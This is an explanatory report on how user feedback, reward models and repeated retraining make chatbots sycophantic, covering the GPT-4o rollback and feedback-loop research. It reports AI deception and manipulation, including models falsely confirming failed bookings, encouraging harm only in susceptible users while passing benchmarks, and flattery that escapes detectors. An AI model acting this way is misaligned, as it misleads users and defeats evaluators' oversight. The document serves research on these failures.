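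Feedback can also change the reply someone gets by changing which model answers, even if each model's own answers stay the same. GPT-5 launched with a router that sent each message to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons for longer. OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals such as people's preferences and when they switched models.

### Memory works without retraining

A chatbot can adapt to one person while the model stays the same. A memory feature stores facts about the user, or parts of earlier chats, and adds them to the text the model receives with a new message. Deleting the memory removes the effect. The memory affects only that user's chats, whereas training changes the model for everyone.

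Memory can still make a model more sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested 14 models on about 3,300 messages designed to invite undue agreement. When a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message, the models wrongly went along with the user 7 percentage points more often. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the cause was probably the match between profile and message, not the extra text.

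Because the users were invented, these figures show how sensitive the models are to a profile, not how often the problem occurs in real use. This sensitivity can also mislead an evaluator who tests for updates by comparing last month's replies with today's on the same account, since memories gathered in between may change the replies even if the company hasn't retrained anything.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

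Nobody can rate every reply that a model produces in training. Developers therefore train a *reward model*, which learns from people's ratings to give any answer a score. When people have compared pairs of answers, the usual method is the Bradley-Terry formula:

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is an answer's score, or reward. Training adjusts the scores until the formula's probabilities fit people's choices as well as possible. The formula predicts an even split when two answers have equal scores. If one answer leads by 1 point, it predicts that 73% of people will prefer that answer, and a 2-point lead raises this to 88%. A single thumbs-up doesn't compare two answers, so a company has to turn it into a score some other way, for example by training a model to predict which answers will get a thumbs-up.

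Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In an idealised version, the result is:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

The number β measures how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". Each answer's probability is its value on the right-hand side divided by the total for all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

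Suppose a user insists that antibiotics cure colds. The starting model agrees with probability 0.30 and corrects the user with probability 0.70. Raters chose the agreeing answer 73% of the time, so it has a reward of 1 and the correcting answer has a reward of 0. With β = 1, the agreeing answer's weight becomes 0.30 × 2.72 = 0.82 and the correcting answer's weight stays at 0.70. The new probability of agreeing is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.70) = 0.54. With β = 2, the probability of agreeing is 0.76.

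The starting probability matters as much as the reward. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, β = 2 would raise this to just 7%, and an answer with zero probability would stay at zero.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Agreement becomes more likely exactly when

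Cov(A, e^(β × reward)) > 0

Cov is the covariance over the starting model's own answers, and it is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Agreement increases if the model's agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than its correcting answers. The increase equals the covariance divided by the average of e^(β × reward) over all answers. In the antibiotics example with β = 1, the increase is 0.36 / 1.52 = 0.24, which raises the probability of agreement from 0.30 to 0.54.

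Average rewards are enough to predict which answers gentle training will make more likely, but a few very high scores can dominate when training is harder. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while one agreeing answer in ten scores 5 and the rest score 0. The agreeing answers average only 0.5, so gentle training (β = 0.1) makes agreement slightly less likely. Harder training (β = 1) makes it much more likely, because the answer that scores 5 is weighted by e⁵, or about 148. A developer who checks only the average rewards would miss this increase.

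Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement when a user suggests or insists on a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with the models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Generating more replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. Training on preferences can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on the question.

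Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, as happens with a thumbs-up. They did not test this, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide a hint. They examined three collections of human choices between replies and subtracted how often people preferred the less agreeable reply from how often they preferred the more agreeable one:

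| Source of the choices | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (volunteers comparing chatbots) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF (paid workers playing the user) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators from five countries) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and much of it came from cases where agreeing was appropriate, such as when the user had a fact right. But for moral and interpersonal claims that deserved a challenge, the preference for agreement was by far the largest in Chatbot Arena, where people bring their own questions. This fits the suspicion that people favor agreement when they rate replies to their own messages, although the collections also differ in topics, models and instructions.

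Using AI judges instead of people may not avoid the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the rules rewarded agreement, and the one for supportiveness marked down replies that challenged the user's position. They then trained a small model on scores from AI judges using these rules. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the rules emphasised a value and 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects, so the result shows a possible risk but not how common it is.

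### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user feedback going wrong began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the model "too sycophantic and annoying".

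The update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

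The formula for reweighting answers shows how this could happen. If the main signal scores a correcting answer 1 point above an agreeing one, and no other signal counts, training with β = 1 lowers the probability of agreeing from 0.30 to 0.14. If a thumbs signal that scores the agreeing answer 1 point higher gets 60% of the weight and the main signal gets 40%, the agreeing answer scores 0.2 points higher overall, and its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.34. These weights are invented because OpenAI did not publish its own.

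Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. The offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared material before users see it, generally looked good. In the A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the launch process measured it.

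OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. Part of the new training rewarded replies that users liked, and the A/B tests checked for the same thing, so they were poor protection against a model that had learned to please people.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

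### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions and heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

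The clearest follow-up came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI scored the model's replies for sycophancy, as well as measuring whether users approved of them, and used the sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. The GPT-5 System Card reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model on a fixed set of messages. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

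*GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the improvement but warns that training against visible flattery may eventually produce flattery that people don't notice. Shapira and colleagues raise a similar concern about penalising agreement in training, because a model can learn to exploit errors in the program that detects agreement. OpenAI's figures can't rule this out because they include only the sycophancy that its own scoring detects.

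Users soon complained that GPT-5 was too formal, and OpenAI made it warmer, with small touches such as "Good question". In a notice that a user quotes in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI said that internal tests had found no increase in sycophancy. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced further tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. According to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026), GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

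It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise about blocking releases. The August 2026 safety report for GPT-5.6 covers emotional reliance but gives no separate score for sycophancy, so outsiders can't compare the model with GPT-5 on that measure. The report also shows that in difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1%. OpenAI released the update anyway, noting that online experiments had found no increase in undesirable replies, and said it would investigate the mismatch. As in April 2025, OpenAI went ahead after live results looked better than other evidence, although this time the online check looked for bad replies, not just satisfied users.

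### Does sycophancy start with preferences?

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) argues that most sycophancy is already present before preference training, the stage many researchers blame for it. A model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, which produces a *base model*. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example conversations so that it replies like an assistant. Preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers, usually comes after that.

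Yang and colleagues tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage. They measured how often the models gave up a correct answer when someone objected, agreed with opinions the user had stated, and were too accommodating when people asked for personal advice. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy:

| Test and model | Base model | After example conversations | After preference training | Final model |
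|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objections, SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Objections, OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Objections, Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice, SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice, OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
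| Advice, Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. It lowered the score in four others, and the average change over all nine was about 0.3 points. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came after preference training, in a final stage that rewards answers a program can check.

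Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of sycophancy in the training data, using a pattern in each model's internal activity that goes with agreeing. The example conversations showed this pattern about as strongly as the preference data, but there were 7 to 43 times as many example conversations. Volume alone is only a rough guide to each dataset's effect, because preference training teaches a model the difference between two answers. In all three models' data, the preferred answers showed the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones.

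Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, reached a different conclusion about one of the same models. They asked OLMo 3 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly and then objected, for example by telling it to admit its mistake. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

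Blank and colleagues also ran an experiment to identify a cause of models giving in to users' objections. For half of OLMo 3's preference data, the developers simply treated a large model's answers as better than a small model's. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to objections. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. Training with the labels swapped, so that the small model's answers counted as better, produced one that gave in 0.6% of the time. Almost none of the conversations in the data contained an objection from the user, so filtering out obviously sycophantic examples would not have helped.

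Preference training can therefore cause sycophancy, but this experiment doesn't show that users' preferences do, because no person chose between the answers in those pairs. The results for OLMo 3 probably differ from those of Yang and colleagues partly because the tests were different. Their test used four increasingly forceful rebuttals, and the model already gave in 60.5% of the time before preference training, which left less room for an increase.

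### Two behaviours with one name

Some of the dispute disappears when researchers separate two kinds of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 copies of open models from different training stages. In one test, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. In another, the user objected after the model had answered.

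Even base models were influenced by a claim placed before the question, and more so when it came from a professor than from a stranger with a poor record. Later training mostly preserved this ranking of sources. But when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models mostly kept their answers. All the models with further training changed their answers more often than their base models did, including those further trained only on example conversations. Preference training then made these changes less common in Tülu 3 and more common in OLMo 2.

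Yao and colleagues also explain why counting changed answers can mislead. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim shifts it by more than its first choice's original lead. If a claim shifts two models by 2 units on the same scale, a model whose first choice led by 1 unit will switch and one whose first choice led by 3 will not, although the claim influenced both equally. Post-training usually increases these leads. A model can therefore look less sycophantic when it has only become more certain, which makes it less likely to change its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

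### How feedback could amplify what it did not create

The formula for reweighting answers multiplies their old probabilities, so it can only strengthen or weaken tendencies the model already has. Training on example conversations could give a model a 30% chance of agreeing with a false belief, and feedback could then raise that chance to 54%.

Even a weak preference can have a large effect. If people choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, its reward is only 0.2 points higher. With β = 10, that lead raises the probability of agreeing from 0.30 to 0.76, the same result as a 1-point lead with β = 2. Developers limit how strongly they optimize for reward, partly because reward models become unreliable on answers unlike those they were trained on.

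Average scores can also hide amplified sycophancy. If the reward favours agreeing with the user on a third of questions and correcting the user on the rest, preference training could make a model more sycophantic on that third while its overall score stays the same or falls. Yang and colleagues' averages are compatible with this. To check, researchers would have to compare the model's answers to the same questions before and after training. If feedback only amplifies existing sycophancy, agreement should rise mainly on questions where the earlier model already agreed fairly often and the reward favours agreeing. If feedback teaches sycophancy from scratch, the model should also start agreeing on questions where it almost never did before.

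Human preferences could also enter through the example conversations. Yang and colleagues point out that many of these examples were written by other companies' models that had already been through preference training. A small open model may therefore pick up habits that users' ratings encouraged in a larger one. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning two copies of a base model on the same questions, one with answers written by people and the other with answers from a commercial chatbot. If only the second copy became sycophantic, the chatbot's answers would be the cause, and cleaning up the later preference data would not prevent it.

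Measuring the effect of users' own ratings would take a different experiment. A company could train two copies of the same model, one with real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and one with the same ratings shuffled randomly among the replies, and then give both the same sycophancy tests. OpenAI has the data to do this, but its published account of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which it called an early assessment, doesn't include a version trained without these ratings. It is still unclear how much of the model's flattery came from them.

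## How users and models shape each other over repeated rounds

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how one round of user feedback can change a model. The new model then changes how people behave, and their behaviour helps to train the next one. Over several rounds of this *feedback loop*, the changes can grow, fade or settle, and a single round doesn't show which will happen.

### Predictions that change what they predict

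*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, sets out the theory of performative prediction, in which a deployed model changes what people do and so changes the data used to train its successor. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic forecast, which may prompt health measures that make the forecast look wrong. Machine learning usually assumes instead that the world stays the same whichever model a developer releases.

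If θ stands for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people produce while that model is in use, the retraining rule is:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average error on data from D(θₜ)

Each new model is the best fit to the data that its predecessor brought about. A model is a *stable point* if retraining on the data it brings about gives the same model.

Suppose an online course tells all new students how likely they are to finish, and a high forecast encourages them. The share who finish is 0.2 + 0.6 × the forecast. If the first forecast is 20%, 32% of students finish. The developers retrain the model, it forecasts 32%, and about 39% finish. The forecasts keep rising in smaller and smaller steps towards 50%, where half of the students finish and retraining no longer changes the forecast.

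The 50% forecast now matches the outcome, but a forecast of 100% would lead 80% of students to finish and would have a lower average squared error, which the developers are trying to minimise. At 50%, the squared error is 0.25 for every student. At 100%, it is 0 for the 80% who finish and 1 for the rest, an average of 0.20. Retraining would still move the forecast away from 100%, because developers who saw 80% of students finish would lower the next forecast to 80%, and later forecasts would fall back to 50%.

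Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, likewise warn that stable points can be far from the best ones. They propose a training method that accounts for how each change to the model will change the data.

The forecasts in the example settle because increasing the forecast by 10 points raises completion by only 6 points. If completion rose by more than 10 points, small differences would grow each round until something else stopped them.

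### Political audiences that could pull chatbots apart

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, describe how differences between chatbots might grow in this way. If Democrats and Republicans prefer different chatbots, and each company trains on its own users' feedback, the chatbots may drift apart politically and attract even more one-sided audiences. The evidence for each part of this loop is of a different kind:

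| Part of the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Party identity affects which chatbot people choose | Experiment with 1,884 people in the US |
| Feedback from different audiences makes models differ | Real models trained on synthetic feedback |
| People respond to those differences when they choose again | Not tested |
| The differences grow over many rounds | Simulation of users and chatbots |

In the team's separately reported experiment on choice, people judged answers from four AI systems and later chose one to use, with payment for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in a later, paid one. Of all participants, 71% returned to a system they had preferred before. The reported statistics imply rates of about 77% when people saw the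 brand names and 65% when they didn't, so brand loyalty explains only part of why people returned.

For the training experiment, Törnberg and colleagues made two copies of the same model. One learned from a synthetic audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. For each of 500 survey questions, a synthetic Democrat preferred the model's answer that was most popular among Democrats in real surveys and rejected the least popular. Synthetic Republicans did the same based on Republicans' survey answers.

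The researchers then gave both copies of each model 160 new questions on which the parties disagree strongly. Qwen2.5-1.5B's copies chose different answers to 40.9% of them, GPT-OSS-20B's to 20.6% and Mistral-7B's to 12.1%, averaged over five training runs each. In every run, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. Qwen's copies diverged almost as often (39.8%) on subjects the researchers had left out of the training questions, but the political difference carried over less consistently in the other two models.

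The 90/10 audiences were a stress test rather than an estimate of who uses today's chatbots. If the parties were equally large and a chatbot attracted 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans, its audience would be only 60/40. The synthetic feedback was also unusually uniform, because members of the same party almost never disagreed with each other. With gentler training, the copies diverged on 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral.

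A smaller test examined a possible remedy, which is to replace some of each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole population:

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

This test used one very small model and one training run per row. In a related test, a run with the same settings as the top row gave 26.9%, so differences of about 5 points may be chance. The fall from 31.9% to 3.8% is much larger. But pooling requires someone to decide whose views count towards the common target, and it would work across the market only if competing companies cooperated.

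### What the simulation adds

No experiment has followed this loop through repeated rounds, so Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four chatbots over 100 rounds. Each user and chatbot had a position between −1 (left) and +1 (right), and users tended to choose a chatbot close to their own position. After each round, the chatbots moved according to this rule:

new position = old position + 0.05 × (average feedback − old position) − 0.01 × old position

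The last term pulls every chatbot back towards the centre. A chatbot at 0.10 whose users' feedback averages 0.30 moves to 0.109. If its audience stayed the same, it would eventually settle at 0.25, but moving right attracts more right-wing users, whose feedback pulls it further right.

The chatbots' final positions correlated at 0.974 with their starting positions, so small accidental differences largely determined which ones ended up on the left or right. When the researchers shuffled the feedback among the chatbots before each update, most of the divergence disappeared, although users still chose chatbots by political fit. The main simulation set users' sensitivity to political differences near the upper end of what the choice experiment supports. Under other plausible assumptions, the differences between the chatbots did not grow.

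The simulation therefore shows what could follow if people notice and respond to the differences that training creates. Törnberg and colleagues propose testing whether they do by letting people choose between the two trained copies without labels. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* tested seven chatbots and found that, apart from Grok, they had changed little in response to shifting politics in Washington, though some openly political chatbots had appeared.

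A company could also serve both parties with one model that adapts to each user. Törnberg and colleagues tested this by training models on feedback labelled with the user's party. Mistral then answered 19 to 24% of new questions differently depending on whether the user was described as a Democrat or a Republican, while Qwen did so for 3 to 4%. Each result comes from one training run.

### Models that learn which users to mislead

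Feedback can produce much more harmful differences in how a model treats its users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, collecting new ratings of the updated model after each round.

In one setting, an assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error and could not see what the tool had done. After training, the assistant often told them the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the false confirmations stopped, but the assistant began to steer users away from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

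In another setting, simulated users discussed personal problems such as drug use. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but 2% rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while still advising everyone else appropriately. This also happened when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

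If a model behaves harmfully only towards the 2% of users who are susceptible, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with those users, and a benchmark that gives no information about the user might include none. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity could not distinguish such a model from the original model. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour towards susceptible users.

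The main model was Llama-3-8B, with checks on Gemma-2 models, all now old. No real users took part, so the study shows that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not how common targeting is. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports that repeated self-training with feedback from well-meaning simulated users gradually made open models less safe.

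In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on ratings that 1,500 people had given chatbots' replies in 2023. Two years later, 530 of the same people compared four models without knowing which was which. They chose the original model's first reply as their favourite 22.0% of the time, compared with 28.5% for a version trained on everyone's ratings and 31.8% for a version also adapted to them personally. The fourth model, which received a description of the user instead of extra training, was chosen 17.7% of the time.

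An automatic judge scored the trained versions about half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and people tended to rate more sycophantic conversations higher. Training another model on these new ratings might have increased sycophancy further, but the researchers stopped after one round. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher on a 100-point scale, so the half-point increase would account for only about 1 of the 4 to 6 points by which people preferred the trained versions to the original.

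In the same study, the model's next reply tended to be more sycophantic after a real user became more flattering, but less sycophantic after a simulated user did. A feedback loop that appears only with simulated users may therefore not occur with real ones.

### How people take on an AI's bias

Users may also pick up a model's errors and pass them on. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people to look briefly at groups of 12 faces and say whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

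The program amplified the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. In the extreme case, where answers are random apart from 53% of them being "sad", a program can't learn anything useful from the faces. Its best strategy is to answer "sad" every time and be right 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained a program on such data, and it did that. When they trained one on accurate answers with the same small bias, the bias stayed at 3 points.

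Another 50 people then did the task with the biased program. For each group of faces, they gave their own answer before seeing the program's, so they could not copy it. Their share of "more sad" answers was 49.9% before working with the program, and rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials with it to 61.4% in the last. By then, they had moved about three quarters of the way from their original rate to the program's.

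People who instead saw other people's answers did not become more biased. Part of the difference came from what people believed about the source. When the researchers presented the program as another person, the share of "more sad" answers reached only 55.3%. The same process can also help, since people who worked with an accurate algorithm on a different task became more accurate.

The effect also appeared with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. White men appeared in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32.4% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38.2% of the time afterward. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

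In these experiments, Glickman and Sharot traced bias from people to AI and back to people, but did not train a second program on the newly biased answers or test how long the bias lasted.

### Finding a loop in a deployed system

A test result describes one model with one group of users at one time. Retraining or changes in users' habits can make it out of date. A single-round test can't show a feedback loop, because the evaluator has to see users change after a model is released and then see that change affect the next model. A good score doesn't rule out a loop either. In the course example, an evaluator who arrived after the forecast had settled at 50% would find it perfectly accurate.

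In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for a feedback loop in real conversations. They suspected that chatbots partly learn their answers from users, who then mistake those answers for independent confirmation of their views. They examined 837,989 conversations from WildChat, a site that gave people access to OpenAI's models for a year, and measured how varied users' ideas about morality, politics and religion were. On their main measure, variety turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model.

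Other results were mixed. Over the whole year, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers tracked heavy users individually, all six measures fell after updates, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. Even a clear drop would show only that messages changed when the model did, not that earlier users' messages had shaped the new version. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know what caused the drops and suggest that AI companies run randomized trials.

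A trial to test whether users and models change each other could begin as an A/B test of a model update, with users assigned at random. If the two groups' questions or ratings later differed, the update would have changed users' behaviour. The company could then train two successors from the same starting model, one on each group's feedback, and give both the same tests. To measure how much models differ by chance, it would also train two copies of the starting model on random halves of one group's feedback. If the successors differed by more than these copies did, the users' changed behaviour would have changed the model.

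Giving each group its own successor model and repeating the process would show how the loop develops. If a gap of 2 points on a fixed test grew to 3 and then 4.5, that would suggest the loop reinforces itself, while a gap that shrank to 1 and then 0.5 would suggest it fades. The tests should measure accuracy or users' welfare as well as approval, because the loop may have shaped what users approve of. Evaluators should also report results separately for different kinds of users, because an average could hide the fact that a model misleads 2% of them.

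Outsiders can't control what a company trains on, but they can ask each new version of its model the same questions and record how the answers change. They would need to vary who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found that standard tests of political bias partly measure how a model adapts to the person it infers is testing it. Even a steady drift in the answers could come from new training data or a deliberate change of policy, so outsiders would still need the company's training records or a trial to trace it to users.

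## How to study people using AI

The easiest way to design a study of people using AI is to start with the question and work out what is needed to answer it. Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot makes people check facts less. They first have to decide "less than what?" They need a group that uses a search engine if that is the comparison, or a record of how often the same people checked facts before using the chatbot if they want to measure a change over time.

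### Three choices

In their paper on interactive evaluation, Ibrahim and colleagues organise the rest of the design around three choices: the scenario, the measure of impact, and the form of participation.

The scenario covers why people use the model and how. The purpose affects who is harmed by a false claim. It could be the user, if he believes a false claim about his medicine, or a job applicant, if a manager repeats a false claim about them. Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish five ways of working with a model: handing over a whole task, leading while the model helps, working jointly on the same thing, dividing up the parts, and chatting without a goal. This matters for fact-checking because someone who hands over a whole report may never look at its individual claims. For this example, the researchers might choose people who look up health and money questions for themselves, one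 at a time.

Using AI can affect what people think, what they do, or the quality of what they produce. Researchers could ask participants how sure they are of an answer, record whether they open a source, and count the errors in their final answers. A week later, they could measure how many new claims participants check without the chatbot.

Ibrahim and colleagues advise writing down the suspected chain of causes first. Here, the model answers fluently without giving sources, the reader sees no need to check, and the reader accepts more false claims. Researchers can use this chain to decide what to vary (whether answers include sources) and what to measure at each step. They should also plant some errors, because checking less does little harm when nearly all the answers are right.

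Researchers can easily pick a measure that answers a different question from the one they are asking. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), 412 Americans rated their trust in political headlines, discussed the headlines with a chatbot, and rated them again. This design can show how checking with a chatbot changes trust, but not whether people would have checked on their own, because participants had to have at least one exchange about each headline.

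Finally, researchers choose whether to study live participants, past conversations, or simulated users. Only live participants can report what they believe after reading an answer, but past conversations are better evidence of how often people ask for a source without being told to.

### What each design can establish

The table applies seven common designs to the fact-checking question.

| Design | Applied to fact-checking | What it can establish | Main weakness |
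|---|---|---|---|
| Short laboratory experiment | Random groups answer questions for an hour with a chatbot or a search engine | Immediate cause and effect | Artificial tasks, no time for habits |
| Longitudinal trial | Random groups do the same for weeks | Whether an effect grows or fades | Dropout |
| Abstention experiment | Regular users give up chatbots for a random length of time | What changes when people interrupt a habit | Includes only people willing to stop |
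| Field trial | A newsroom gives a chatbot to randomly chosen reporters | The effect of offering the tool in real work | Reporters without it may borrow it |
| Company logs | Software counts requests for sources in millions of chats | How common a behaviour is | No view of what people do outside the app |
| Donated conversations | Researchers follow the same people's chats over years | How individuals' use changes | Few donors, who choose to take part |
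| Survey panel | The same people report their checking every few months | Changes in attitudes and in life outside the app | Faulty memory, no proof of cause |

Two study designs can give very different results in the same population. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 US voters to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (regular payments to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of these also had a single, openly persuasive conversation during the final survey. The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved them by 0.36.

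The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the hidden-persuasion group never saw a mention. This rarity only partly explains why hidden persuasion had a smaller effect than open persuasion. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the group's average effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those the argument reached. That is still far below the 0.36 for open persuasion, perhaps because a passing mention is weaker than a whole conversation. The sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

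The single conversation was a sound test of how persuasive a chatbot can be once a discussion starts, but the researchers made sure that one took place. A laboratory study of fact-checking has the same limitation. If researchers give participants twenty claims and tell them to judge each one, the results show how well people check claims but not how often they would think to do so unprompted.

Small descriptive studies can help researchers decide what to measure. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) studied 11 workers in South Korea who went four working days without language models, wrote at least five diary entries a day, and then gave interviews. A study of 11 volunteers with no comparison group can't reliably estimate an effect, but their diaries might show, for example, that people miss the chatbot most for quick factual questions, which a larger study could then test.

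### Records of ordinary use

Chat logs avoid the artificial setting of an experiment because they record people using the chatbot for their own purposes. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify a representative sample of conversations. The sample had about 1.1 million conversations, all from consumer accounts, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. It therefore excludes company accounts, whose users may check the chatbot's answers differently.

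Shares taken from logs are easy to misread because the number of requests of one kind can rise while their share falls. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports a large fall in share, but if total requests had doubled over the same period, the number of writing requests would have risen by nearly a quarter (2 × 21 / 34 = 1.24).

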